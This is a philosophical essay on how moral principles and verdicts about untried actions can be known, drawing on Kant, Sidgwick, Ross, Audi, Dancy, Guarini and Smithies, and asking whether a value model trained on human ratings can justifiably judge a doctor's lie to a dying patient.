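Some philosophers think that the most basic moral principles are like axioms in mathematics, which we know by thinking about them rather than by counting cases. On this view, we can judge an untried action by noticing that it falls under a principle we already know. If it is wrong to deceive people who trust us, and a patient trusts a doctor, then it would be wrong for the doctor to lie to the patient by saying that the treatment is working. This would follow even if nobody had ever told a lie or rated how good or bad one was.

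The last step is simple logic. The hard parts are knowing the principle and finding one strong enough to settle the case.

### Kant on examples

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that one could not give morality "worse advice" than by trying to derive it from examples. An example can't teach us what is right unless we already recognise what it shows as right, and we need moral principles to do that. Kant applied this even to Jesus, whom we must compare with our ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as holy. He thought examples could still encourage us by showing that people can do what morality requires.

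If Kant is right, raters who mark down a patient's lie about drinking must already have a principle to judge it by, and that principle doesn't get its authority from their ratings. The ratings could still be evidence for someone else, just as a student who copies a good mathematician's answers has evidence about arithmetic, even though the mathematician didn't work from a list of answers. A value model might learn in the same way from raters who know the principles.

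Kant also argues that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity for every rational being, and that experience of human beings can't show that anything holds so widely. He thinks reason can require actions that no one has yet performed. For example, we owe our friends complete honesty even if there has never been an honest friend. On this view, it doesn't matter that an action is untried. But the argument about necessity is weaker against someone who uses experience only as evidence, because experience might make a necessary truth more probable without proving it, as with the long multiplication in the previous section.

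Kant thought we still need judgement sharpened by experience to tell which cases a moral law applies to. A doctor who knows that lying is wrong might need such judgement to see that a carefully worded half-truth is a kind of lie. It is easier to see that "The treatment is working" is a lie, because the doctor knows it is false. Kant gave "You ought not to lie" as an example of a moral law, and held that such duties allow no exceptions for relieving distress. It follows directly that it would be wrong for the doctor to say this, but only from a principle that many careful people reject.

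### Sidgwick's tests

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wanted to distinguish principles that really are self-evident from those that are only familiar. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, gives four tests:

1. The terms of the principle must be clear and precise.
2. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It must be consistent with the other principles we accept as self-evident.
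4. Other people must not deny it, unless we have more reason to suspect an error in their thinking than in our own.

We need the second test because we can easily mistake other things for insight. Sidgwick observes that people often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right, yet on reflection they admit that custom determines what is polite. A moral rule may likewise seem self-evident only because we have heard it all our lives or strongly want to believe it.

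Most common-sense rules fail these tests. Nearly everyone accepts a vague rule against deception, but the agreement disappears when we specify whether it covers a doctor who leaves out a grim prognosis, or one who misleads a patient with true statements. The people Pugh and colleagues surveyed disagreed about whether misleading truths are as bad as lies.

Other principles, which Sidgwick calls "sham-axioms", seem self-evident only because they are empty. "We ought to give every man his own" sounds informative, but "his own" means whatever it is right for him to have. Similarly, nobody would deny that doctors must not deceive patients without justification, but we still have to decide whether sparing a dying man distress is a justification.

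The principles that Sidgwick accepts are very abstract. One is that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it can't be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different people. Another is that a smaller good now is not preferable to a greater good later just because it comes sooner. A third is that we should give anyone else's good as much weight as our own, unless it is smaller or we are less able to know or achieve it. Sidgwick does not include "I ought to speak the truth", which he thinks may well be true but needs further justification.

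Sidgwick admits that we can't tell what to do in a particular case just by applying such axioms. They require the doctor to take the patient's good as seriously as the doctor's own, and not to count relief today for more than equal distress next week. But the doctor would still have to find out whether false hope is good for a dying man and what the lie would lead to.

### Ross's duties and the two pairs of matches

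Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, finds many more principles self-evident. They concern what he calls prima facie duties, which correspond to pro tanto reasons. He thinks we have such duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs we have done, return favours, distribute happiness according to merit, help others, improve ourselves and avoid injuring people. He counts the duty not to lie as part of the duty to keep promises, because he thinks we implicitly undertake to tell the truth when we enter a conversation.

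Ross thinks these principles become self-evident when we have "sufficient mental maturity" and have given them enough attention. We then need no proof or further evidence, though the principles may not be obvious to everyone. He also thinks they would hold in any possible universe that contained moral agents, so they would cover actions that nobody has performed.

Ross compares how we learn moral principles with how we learn arithmetic. We find that two matches and two more make four matches, and that two balls on a wire and two more make four balls. By reflecting on this, we see that it is in the nature of two and two to make four. Similarly, we first see that keeping one promise is prima facie right, and then that keeping another is. Eventually we see that prima facie rightness belongs to the nature of keeping any promise. Ross calls this "intuitive induction" in *The Knowledge of What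 Is Right*, a chapter of a later book. Winter (2012), in *How Are Ethical Principles Known?*, finds a similar idea in Aristotle.

It is very different from enumerative induction, in which more cases mean more support. Suppose we treat promises as draws from an urn, and start by thinking that any proportion of right promise-keepings from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If all of the first n cases are right, the probability that the next m will all be right too is

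(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The probability that the principle will hold in the next case is 92% after it has held in 10 cases and 99.9% after 1,000. But even after 1,000 cases, the probability that it will hold in all of the next 1,000 is only about 50%, and this falls towards zero as the number of further cases increases. On these assumptions, no number of cases makes it likely that the principle holds without exception.

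Counting matches prompts us to see that two and two make four, but once we see it, we no longer need the cases as evidence, so their number hardly matters. One person may need one case and another may need twenty, but neither becomes surer by counting a thousand more. If we once counted five matches, we would suspect that we had miscounted, and wouldn't start to think that two and two make four only 99.9% of the time.

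Ross thinks one case can be enough because we see in it that the act is prima facie right *as the keeping of a promise*. What we see includes the reason, which also applies to the next promise. A rating of "acceptable" doesn't include a reason, so we couldn't use the 1,000 ratings of deceptions discussed earlier to decide which generalisation to accept.

But we might be wrong about why keeping promises is right. Perhaps it is right only because it maintains trust. Ross replies by imagining two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Whether he keeps it can't affect anyone's general confidence in promises, but Ross thinks he still has a duty to keep it. If we agree, we learn more from this one case about which explanation is right than from thousands of ordinary promises, because keeping those also maintains trust.

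Ross also needs the reason to count the same way in every case. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its size, and he thinks keeping a promise is likewise prima facie right whatever else is true of the act. Holists about reasons would reject this comparison.

Ross thinks we usually judge acts without deducing verdicts from moral principles, even once we know the principles. He says that when we see an act as a lie, we see directly that it is wrong by its nature. In his view, we deduce verdicts from a principle mainly when we have accepted it on authority, or when we remember it but have forgotten the argument for it. His example of the second case is the rule against indiscriminate charity, which is based on the consequences of such charity.

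For rules of this kind, the number of cases does matter. Ross thinks people have explored the consequences of various types of action for countless generations, and that anyone who lightly breaks the resulting rules sets a very narrow experience against a very wide one. A value model trained on the ratings of experienced people might capture some of this knowledge.

He is much less hopeful about using induction to find out what makes actions right. To test whether right actions are always those with the best consequences, we would have to trace the consequences of many actions for everyone they affected, indefinitely into the future. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the actions were right because of their good consequences.

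### What the doctor can know

The doctor's lie would break the implicit undertaking to tell the truth. The duty doesn't lapse because the patient may die before discovering the lie, as we can see from the two dying men. The doctor also has a duty to relieve the patient's distress, and perhaps a stricter one not to cause it. Ross would say that we know each of these duties, but he denies that we can know what the doctor ought to do overall.

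We can have at most what Ross calls "probable opinion" about whether an act is right overall. The verdict isn't self-evident, because when an act has features that count for and against it, we are aware of taking "a moral risk". It doesn't follow from self-evident principles either, because there is no principle for combining the duties. Ross compares this with judging a poem, whose beauty we can't calculate from a list of its merits and defects.

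Ross claims that we know the separate considerations, but he leaves open how they combine. Reflection on these duties therefore leaves the same gap as the ratings did in our earlier example of a missing combination.

Sometimes the opinion can be fairly secure. In *The Knowledge of What Is Right*, Ross suggests that we can estimate values only as ranges. If A is worth 2 to 3 units, B is worth 3 to 4 and C is worth 5 to 7, then A and B together are worth 5 to 7, and we can't say whether C is worth more. If C is worth at least 8, it is worth more. He thinks duties can also be compared on a single scale. Suppose the doctor's duty not to lie has a weight of 3 to 6. If a lie would spare the patient a little embarrassment, and sparing him that is worth at most 1, the lie is wrong. If it would spare him distress, and sparing him that is worth 4 to 5, we can't tell whether the lie is wrong.

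Ross accepts that equally good people will reach different verdicts in such cases. They can't all be right, but it is often impossible to say who is.

### What it takes to understand a principle

If Ross's principles are self-evident, it is odd that intelligent people deny them. The philosopher Robert Audi makes this less odd by defining a self-evident proposition as one that we are justified in believing if we adequately understand it. We can understand such a proposition without believing it, so a person might understand the principle about lying and still doubt it.

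In *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification* (2018), Audi adds that adequate understanding has several dimensions and takes more than knowing what the words mean. For example, someone could know what "lie" and "wrong" mean without noticing that a pro tanto reason against lying is compatible with some lies being right. In *Intuition, inference, and rational disagreement in ethics* (2008), Audi says intuitionists typically take basic moral principles to be self-evident, but not judgements about particular acts. We might still be justified in making such a judgement intuitively, without inferring it from anything.

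Audi also disagrees with Ross about proof. According to *On Audi's Marriage of Ross and Kant*, Ross sometimes said that if a proposition doesn't need proof, it can't be proved. Audi argues that a self-evident proposition may also follow from others. We could then check a principle without relying entirely on how evident it seems.

*Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding* (2016) argues that understanding a claim can't justify believing it, since we understand plenty of claims that we have no reason to accept. On this view, the justification comes from an intuition that the claim is true, and calling the claim self-evident adds nothing to it.

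Kappel (2002) makes the more practical objection that Audi's definition commits him to so little that it is hard to show that any moral principle is self-evident, since a person can understand such a principle without believing it, and can believe it without realising that it is self-evident. The objection seems fair, because Audi tells us what would justify belief in a principle against deception but gives little help to someone who wonders whether they have understood it adequately.

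### Swinburne's argument from realism

*How to Define ‘Moral Realism’* (Swinburne, 2024) argues that if any moral judgement is true, there must be necessary moral principles behind it. The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose the doctor's lie would be wrong. It would be wrong because of some of its non-moral features, so any other action with exactly those features would be wrong too, which gives us a general principle.

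A moral principle might hold only under certain conditions. For example, "people ought not to smoke" may be true only because smoking damages health. In that case, "where smoking damages health, people ought not to smoke" holds whether or not smoking damages health. If we keep adding conditions and exceptions to the principle, we reach one that holds in every possible world. To discover such a principle, we have to consider all conceivable circumstances, including those that never arise, and we can do that only by thinking. So if we can discover it at all, we discover it a priori.

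Contingentists such as Rosen would reject the first step. If the argument does work, some principle covers the doctor's lie, but we may not be able to find it, and it may be too long to use. It might list dozens of facts about the illness, the patient's wishes and the family. Swinburne finds it natural to think that narrow principles follow from wider ones, but his argument doesn't require this.

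In *Necessary Moral Principles* (2015), Swinburne says that the moral principles we know by reflection must be logically necessary, meaning that denying one leads to a contradiction. But he concedes that denying even an obviously true moral principle doesn't seem contradictory if "moral" just means "important overall, for reasons that apply to everyone alike". He therefore adds to the definition that a system of principles counts as moral only if it includes almost all of certain "moral fixed points", an idea he takes from Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau. One of his examples is that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you.

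This works less well for the doctor than for torture, because no fixed point settles whether we may lie to comfort the dying. For disputed cases Swinburne relies on reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust principles and judgements to fit each other. He compares it with the way philosophers analysed the word "remember", looking for a simple account that fitted very many examples well and very few badly. For example, a man who believes he did something only because he read about it in his diary doesn't remember doing it, so a good account must not count him as remembering.

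Cases therefore have a larger role in Swinburne's account than in Ross's. A principle becomes more probable as it fits more of them, and simplicity counts in its favour, much as it does when we fit a curve to data. The main difference from curve fitting is that the cases can be imaginary. Swinburne also relies on the hypothesis that enough reflection would lead all human communities to the same principles. He accepts that if it wouldn't, there would be more than one sense of "moral realism". The doctor's lie might then be wrong in one sense of "morally wrong" and not in another.

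### Disagreement and slavery

Ross and Sidgwick both reflected carefully on truth-telling, but only Ross found a self-evident duty there. Part of the difference may be verbal, because Ross claims only that being a lie counts against an action, while Sidgwick considered the unqualified statement "I ought to speak the truth". But they also disagree about promises. Ross reports that he sincerely tried and failed to give up the belief that promises bind us apart from their good effects. He advises anyone who doesn't share this belief to reflect again, but Sidgwick could have given him the same advice.

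By Sidgwick's fourth test, neither of two people who disagree should be certain. If you have no more reason to suspect an error in the other person's thinking than in your own, comparing the two judgements should leave you neutral, at least for a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intuitionism in Ethics* answers the general objection from disagreement by saying that self-evident moral truths are substantive and so may not be obvious. This explains how people could disagree about a self-evident truth, but it doesn't show which of them has seen it.

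Ross himself replies that people mostly disagree about how much the duties weigh, not whether they exist. Some evidence supports this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists and anthropologists have found a few core values in all cultures, including benevolence, fairness and loyalty, which people interpret and rank differently. However, the list also includes respect for authority and personal purity, which Ross leaves out, so universal acceptance can't be enough to make a value self-evident in his sense. The reply also helps least in cases like the doctor's, where we disagree about the weights.

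Slavery is a harder problem, since many thoughtful people accepted it for centuries. Ross mentions William Wilberforce, who became convinced of a duty that many around him didn't recognise and devoted his life to ending slavery. Ross says intuitionists can welcome such discoveries because they treat only a few very general principles as self-evident. A slaveholder could have known that it is prima facie wrong to injure people, but failed to apply this to slaves because of self-interest or false beliefs about them.

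This is a plausible account of what went wrong, but it means the second of our three steps can fail on an enormous scale. Sidgwick's axiom about A and B wouldn't have prevented this failure, because it requires a reasonable ground for treating two people differently, and slaveholders thought they had one. Ross's claim that the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" are the data of ethics is also less reassuring when some of those people owned slaves, though he does say we should reject convictions that conflict with others that better survive reflection.

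### When a repugnant claim seems self-evident

A man might find it self-evident that the suffering of foreigners doesn't matter. On Audi's account the claim isn't self-evident, because it is false, and no amount of understanding would justify believing it. But the man thinks he understands it perfectly well, and could say that we don't. If intuitions themselves provide justification, as others hold, he seems to start with some reason for his belief, though he may lose that reason when he considers other evidence.

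Sidgwick's tests can help here. We could ask the man whom he counts as a foreigner. If he travels abroad he becomes one, and his principle then implies that his own suffering no longer matters, so he will probably want to revise it. But a cleverer bigot could make the principle precise and consistent, and then the only remaining objection from Sidgwick's tests would be that other people deny it, which is also true of Ross's principles.

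### Intuitions and upbringing

Someone whose parents always punished lying may find it self-evident that lying is wrong, but with different parents they might have found something else self-evident. Ross replies that we can't all have accepted moral principles on authority. If A learned a principle from B, and B from C, the chain must eventually reach someone who recognised it without being told.

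That doesn't follow, because the first person to hold a principle might have found it useful or turned a habit into a rule, without any insight into it. Ross himself says that people helped one another by instinct before anyone thought of it as a duty.

Sidgwick instead replies that nobody has discredited his axioms by showing that the causes of our belief in them tend to produce false beliefs. But causes unrelated to the truth of the axioms would also discredit them. If you learned that a hypnotist had chosen one of your beliefs by tossing a coin, you should stop relying on it, even though a coin toss is no more likely to pick a false belief than a true one.

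The comparison with arithmetic is a better defence. We learned from teachers that two and two make four, but this doesn't undermine our knowledge, because we can now see for ourselves that it's true. Ross thinks we can tell by careful introspection when we have made the same progress in morality. Sidgwick's example of etiquette gives some reason to doubt this, since a well-trained person can feel just as sure about a mere custom.

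*Reflections on Reflection in Robert Audi's Moral Intuitionism* asks whether we also need beliefs about how reliable our reflection is. If we do, a conviction that the doctor's lie is wrong is as hard to check as the raters' verdicts were. A person who understands why deception counts against an action has a reason that a value model's low score doesn't provide. But someone who had only learned other people's disapproval of lying, as the model did, could feel just as certain.

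## Judging a new action without a principle

A nurse overhears a doctor lie to a dying patient by saying that the treatment is working. She is sure the lie is wrong, but she accepts some other lies and can't name a principle that separates them from this one. Her verdict might still be justified. She might have inferred it directly from other cases, responded to the reasons in this one, or deduced it from the non-moral facts. Philosophers have defended all three possibilities, and any of them might help justify relying on a value model, which gives verdicts without stating a principle.

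### From old cases to new ones

In *Moral particularism and transduction*, Harman (2005) thinks that someone can reasonably accept a particular moral judgement without already accepting an exceptionless principle, even a tacit one that they couldn't put into words. He relies on Vladimir Vapnik's idea of transduction. Ordinarily, a learning program uses rated cases to choose a rule, then applies it to new cases. In transduction, the program uses the rated cases together with the unrated cases that have come up to look for the best labels for those unrated cases alone.

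Suppose we place doctors' statements on a scale from 0 (complete openness) to 10 (an outright lie), and people have rated only the two extremes, 0 as acceptable and 10 as wrong. A program that has to choose a general rule might put the cutoff halfway, at 5. Now suppose it must judge six unrated statements, at 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. A transductive program, which only has to label these six, can divide them at the widest gap, between 6 and 9. It would then label the statement at 6 as acceptable, whereas the halfway rule would label it as wrong. The transductive program also chooses among only seven ways to divide the six statements, rather than among infinitely many cutoffs.

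This helps only if acceptable and wrong statements form separate clusters with few cases in between. Strangely, a statement's label also depends on which other new statements are being judged. If the new statements had been at 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the widest gap would have been between 1 and 6, and the program would have labelled the same statement at 6 wrong. What other doctors said that week might affect what we have reason to believe about a statement, though surely not whether it is wrong. Harman and Kulkarni suggest that transduction could explain some experiments in which people's judgements look inconsistent.

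According to Harman, statistical learning theory shows that transduction can be more effective than generalising first, so relying on it can be reasonable, including in ethics. Whether people reason this way is a difficult empirical question.

Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, objects that half of the idea is old. Mill had described inference from one case to a similar one. Bertrand Russell had argued that if we know certain men have died, it is better to infer directly that Socrates is mortal than to infer first that all men are, because the claim about Socrates is more probable. In the previous section's urn calculation, for example, we could be much surer of the next case than of the next 1,000.

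Thagard thinks skipping the generalisation may make us more reliable but leave us understanding less. Someone who has seen many drunk people can recognise another by comparison. But to explain why the person is staggering, they need the generalisation that people who drink a lot lose control of their movements.

Thagard accepted that transduction is new in using information about which new cases have come up, but he knew of no experiment showing that people use such information when they learn concepts. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, replied that Thagard and Shafer both used the word "transduction" too broadly. Shafer included methods that predict one case, then add its correct answer to the data before predicting the next. In Vapnik's sense, we learn only that the new cases have come up, and never learn their correct answers. This makes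 transduction suitable for untried actions, which nobody has rated.

Harman and Kulkarni also doubt that all of Thagard's examples of inference without rules really lack rules. A simple neural network with fixed weights defines a rule because it always gives the same output for the same input. A method that copies the label of the most similar known case also defines one.

Even real transduction, like the similarity-based methods described earlier, depends on how we measure similarity. The doctor's lie is close to lies that hide mistakes if we compare actions by how open they are, but it might be close to honest comfort if we compare them by how much distress they spare.

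### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, thinks no such scale could work for every case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends holism about reasons with an example about belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I believe I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. It is then no longer a reason to believe the thing is red, rather than a reason that has been outweighed.

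Reasons for action, too, can count for an act in one case and against it in another. An action's being illegal is often a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it in protest if the law interferes with people's private lives. Dancy sees no reason why moral considerations should be more regular. Being considerate is normally good, but wiping a torturer's brow is no better for being considerate. A promise normally gives us a reason to keep it, but it may not if we have already promised not to keep our next three promises.

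A holist can accept that deception counts against the doctor's lie, but we can't conclude this merely because deception counted against other actions. In a bluffing game, for example, deception doesn't count against a player's bluff at all.

One response is to complicate the principle by saying that a promise gives us a reason to keep it unless the promised act is immoral or someone extracted the promise by force. Dancy replies that the absence of force is an "enabling condition", which allows the promise to be a reason but isn't itself a reason to keep it. Adding such conditions guarantees that there is a reason somewhere in the situation, but Dancy doesn't see why a reason should need a guarantee. He may be right about reasons, but a guarantee would still be useful to someone who wants to predict the status of an untried action.

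Holism is also compatible with principles if the conditions under which a feature counts follow a pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kant as an example. He arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy has said that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Either way, holism means we can't assume a feature will count the same way in a new case.

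Dancy still thinks we can learn from experience. If a feature mattered in one case, it might well matter in the next, so we should check whether it does. He compares this with knowing the word "and". The word usually joins two things, but a competent speaker isn't confused by "the smoke rose higher and higher", or by a parent who finds a child out of bed and says, "And what do you think you are doing?" The nurse may have seen patients lose the chance to say goodbye because nobody told them the truth, and she doesn't need a principle to wonder whether this patient will lose it too.

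On this view, we learn from earlier cases what to look for, but the new case has to justify the verdict. Some particularists compare moral judgement to perception. Untried actions are awkward for them, because we sometimes know that an action would be wrong before there is anything to perceive. Dancy accepts that our basic moral knowledge is a priori, even though it is knowledge of contingent facts about what is a reason for what in a particular case. Others compare moral judgement to a skill that works widely but can fail in utterly new circumstances. It would then be most useful for actions similar to earlier ones and least useful for actions with a feature that nobody has met before.

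### Does learning require a pattern?

If moral reasons were too irregular, it would be hard to see how anyone learned to apply words like "right". Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith use this thought against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. Moral properties supervene on non-moral ones, so worlds that are alike in every non-moral respect are alike morally.
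2. It follows that we could in theory list all the non-moral ways for an action to be right, and anything on the list would be right.
3. The list may be infinite, so nobody could learn the word "right" by meeting every item on it.
4. But we can apply the word to new actions, so the items must have something in common that a learner can pick up.
5. A generalisation that links this common element to rightness is a moral principle.

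Dancy rejects the fourth step. Birds typically fly and have feathers, but penguins can't fly and some chicks have no feathers. According to a theory from psychology, we learn the word "bird" from typical features and apply it to anything that has enough of them. Dancy thinks we could learn "right" in the same way.

The reply does show that the items needn't all share a feature. Suppose there are five typical features, and an action is right if it has at least three. Sixteen combinations qualify, and no feature appears in all of them. But "at least three of these five" is still a pattern, and a short one, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that this is what the learner has picked up.

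Dancy's reply also fits badly with holism. Having feathers always counts towards being a bird, even if it isn't essential. If a moral feature can count for one action and against another, counting the typical features won't tell us whether an action is right. Dancy could say that learners also pick up how features affect one another, but then he needs another account of how they learn this.

It seems right, as the pattern argument has it, that people who can reliably judge new cases must be responding to some regularity. But that regularity may be too complex to state, and it may not settle every case. For example, competent users of the word "wrong" disagree about the doctor's lie.

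### Guarini's neural networks

When Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged particularists to explain moral learning, Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Marcello Guarini examined the suggestion by training small networks on moral cases. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. The cases draw on six motives, such as revenge and self-defence, and eight consequences, such as saving many innocent people. The network takes in one phrase at a time and uses a copy of its previous internal state as short-term memory. Guarini trained it to output 1 for permissible actions and −1 for impermissible ones.

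In the simulations he analyses, Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Training worked far better when he also gave the network a verdict on the incomplete case after each phrase. Some networks couldn't learn the task without these verdicts.

The most interesting cases resemble Judith Jarvis Thomson's story about a violinist. In the story, you wake to find that kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone for the same purpose as impermissible. After training on four cases of each kind, the network classified all 33 test cases of each kind as intended.

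The cases were mostly new combinations of familiar features, so Guarini examined what each feature contributed. The network had not been trained on "Jack kills Jill" as a complete case, and it classified the case as impermissible. When Guarini replaced the action with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the result as permissible. This suggests that killing counted against an action, escaping a burden counted for it, and killing outweighed escaping a burden when both were present.

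A holist could object that killing-to-escape-a-burden might work only as a whole, with no separate contribution from its parts. Guarini therefore examined the network's 24 hidden units, which lie between its input and output. Their values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, where similar cases tend to lie near each other. Killing and revenge generally moved cases in one direction, while self-defence and relieving extreme suffering moved them in the other. By a measure of distance that accounts for how spread out a cluster is, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases, even though the network classified it as impermissible. This is much easier to explain if escaping a burden pulls the case towards permissibility than if the combination has no separate parts.

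Guarini concludes that what he calls contributory standards best describe the network. These are pro tanto principles that fix whether a feature counts for or against an action, but let its weight vary. Planning, for instance, might make killings in a bank robbery worse, but make killings in a just war less bad by keeping them under control. So Guarini agrees with Dancy that reasons depend on context, but denies that we have to accept full holism.

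The experiment weakens Dancy's appeal to neural networks, because a network that was taught no principles came to behave much as if it had some. It is weaker evidence about morality, because Guarini chose the correct answers and the network could only learn the pattern in them. If he had labelled the cases so that killing sometimes counted in favour of an action, a network might well have learned that instead.

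Contributory standards also leave the doctor's lie undecided. Suppose deception always counts against an action and sparing distress always counts for it. With the weights from our earlier example, the lie scores −2 + 3 = +1. If deceiving a dying patient is three times as bad as an ordinary deception, the lie scores −6 + 3 = −3, even though each feature still counts in the same direction.

### Deducing a verdict from the facts

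In *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, Smithies argues that we can reach moral verdicts without relying on earlier cases or principles. If we know that some teenagers are torturing a cat just for fun, we can deduce that they are doing something wrong. Smithies thinks this deduction doesn't need another premise, such as "it is always wrong to torture a cat just for fun", though most philosophers would say it does. Similarly, we can deduce that a ball is coloured from the fact that it is red, without first knowing that all red things are coloured. Witnesses to a murder can also know that it is wrong without being able to state a principle that distinguishes it from killing in self-defence or in a just war.

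Supervenience implies that the complete non-moral facts make the moral verdict necessary, but that doesn't mean we can deduce the verdict from those facts. Water necessarily contains oxygen, yet an ancient scientist couldn't have deduced that a glass of water contained oxygen. Smithies therefore relies on a stronger relation, "evidential entailment". One claim evidentially entails another if no possible evidence could make the first more probable than the second. For example, if we are 80% confident that the teenagers are torturing the cat rather than acting in a play, we should be at least 80% confident that they are doing something wrong.

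Smithies doesn't offer a general test for evidential entailment, but argues that we can explain moral knowledge better if non-moral facts evidentially entail moral ones. For example, if someone we trust tells us that the teenagers are only acting, we lose our reason to believe that they are doing wrong, as we would expect if we had inferred this from what they seemed to be doing.

The same reasoning works for actions that nobody has performed. We can suppose that someone tortures a cat just for fund and deduce that this person acts wrongly. We can then drop the supposition and conclude that if anyone tortures a cat just for fun, they act wrongly. We know this general principle a priori, because we reached it without using any observations. Smithies thus reverses the usual order, in which we need a principle to judge an imagined case.

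Smithies's account also applies to the man in the previous section who found it self-evident that foreigners' suffering doesn't matter. If he can always reach the truth that it does matter by reasoning from suppositions, he can't be justified in believing that it doesn't, however obvious that seems to him.

### Endless exceptions

Most moral verdicts are harder to deduce than the one about the cat. If a friend has broken a promise, it doesn't follow that he acted wrongly, since he may have been rescuing a drowning toddler. We could add the premise that he had no good enough reason, but that is a moral claim, and a list of the exceptions in non-moral terms would never end.

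Smithies replies that we know endlessly many things that we can't list. Anyone looking around an office knows that it contains no elephants, waterfalls, tightrope walkers and so on. We needn't have thought about each of these, as long as we would immediately say it wasn't there if someone asked. In the same way, we can know that none of the endless possible excuses applies to our friend.

Small doubts can add up. If there were 1,000 independent excuses and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of applying, the chance that none applied would be only about 37%. Smithies notes the general problem and mentions a possible solution, which is that knowledge requires a probability of 1 only among the possibilities that matter in the context.

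The reply seems only to postpone the difficulty for imagined actions. We know many things about an actual friend that make a drowning toddler unlikely, but merely supposing that somebody breaks a promise doesn't rule one out. We could also suppose that the rest of the world is as we know it to be, but then we would be relying on experience, and the resulting principle wouldn't be a priori. The cat example avoids this problem because "just for fun" already excludes other motives. Smithies's method may therefore give us principles about gratuitous cruelty, but not a usable principle about promises or lies.

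The doctor's lie raises a different problem from that of unknown excuses. We know that the lie spares the patient distress, and want to know whether this makes it permissible. Smithies would say that if the non-moral facts entail that the lie is wrong, anyone who knows those facts is in a position to deduce that it is wrong, but may not be competent to do so. In hard cases, Smithies recommends reflecting on how the facts matter morally, or deferring to someone with more moral expertise. On this view, disagreement about the lie is never perfectly rational, though it can be reasonable by ordinary human standards. That may be true, but it doesn't help us find out which side is right.

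### Does it matter that a value model gives no reasons?

A value model differs somewhat from all of these. It learns from cases, but it normally finishes learning before a new case comes up, so, unlike in transduction, its score for the doctor's lie doesn't depend on which other new cases need judging. It resembles one of Smithies's deductions because it needs no moral premise to get from a non-moral description to a verdict. But if we reversed all the ratings and retrained it, its verdicts would probably reverse too, whereas what the facts entail doesn't depend on anyone's ratings.

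A learned value model is closest to a particularist judge, because a large network can let a feature count for an action in one setting and against it in another. The network does define a rule, as Harman and Kulkarni point out, but nobody could reason with that rule. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to use consciously. He calculates that 200 million lines of computer code would fill about 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes. At one parameter per line, a network with a billion parameters would fill about 5,000.

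However, Dancy's judge still relies on reasons. When Dancy says "that is stealing, and therefore wrong", he is saying what makes this action wrong, without applying a principle about stealing. We can't tell from a score of −3 what makes the doctor's lie wrong, or whether the model has responded to the deception at all.

People can know things without being able to explain them. Wodak (2019), in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, points out that we can tell "this sentence are ungrammatical" is ungrammatical, although most of us would struggle to state the rules of agreement accurately. We might know and apply complicated moral rules in the same way. So the nurse's inability to state a principle doesn't by itself make her verdict unjustified, and the same goes for a verdict we accept from a value model.

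Whether a belief is justified depends partly on what it is based on. Wodak describes an onlooker who sees an adult hit a child in a car park. The onlooker has good reason to believe that the adult acted wrongly, but believes it only because the adult is black and the onlooker is prejudiced. The belief is true, but the onlooker isn't justified in holding it. A value model has a similar fault if it gives the doctor's lie a low score only because the transcript mentions cancer, as in our earlier example.

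Grammar is also easier to check than morality, because what speakers accept largely determines what is grammatical. Unless constructivism is true, raters' approval doesn't determine what is morally right in the same way. We therefore need less explanation to trust a score as a prediction of approval than as a moral verdict.

A good record may be enough for us to trust the model's judgement of an ordinary conversation, just as we might trust an experienced nurse who couldn't explain herself. But the doctor's lie differs from the cases in that record, so a reason would be more useful. If the nurse said the lie was wrong because it stopped the patient from deciding how to spend his last weeks, we could ask whether he wanted to make that decision. We could reconsider her verdict if he had asked the doctor never to give him bad news.

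## Combining principles with rated cases

Suppose the nurse turns her reason into the principle that it is wrong to take away people's chance to decide how to spend their last weeks. She then tests it on other cases. Under the principle, it is also wrong for a doctor to respect a patient's request not to hear bad news, but she thinks that doctor does nothing wrong. She could change her mind about the doctor, or limit the principle to patients who want to know. If she limits it, her verdict on the original lie depends on whether that patient wanted to know, so she may have to reconsider that verdict too.

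One method starts with considered judgements, which are those we make confidently and without distraction, and don't keep changing. We then look for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever we are more willing to give up. Philosophers call the state in which these revisions end reflective equilibrium, and often use the same name for the method. The resulting principles apply to untried actions, and a firm enough judgement about an untried action can change a principle.

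Training a value model, by contrast, adjusts only the function and leaves the ratings as they are.

### McGrath's objections and a social reply

In *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath argues against the ambitious view that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately depends on reflective equilibrium. As Phillips explains, one objection is that moral knowledge doesn't require this method. Ordinary people know that slavery is wrong without having systematically compared principles with cases. If the method were the only way to gain moral knowledge, unusually reflective people would have most of it.

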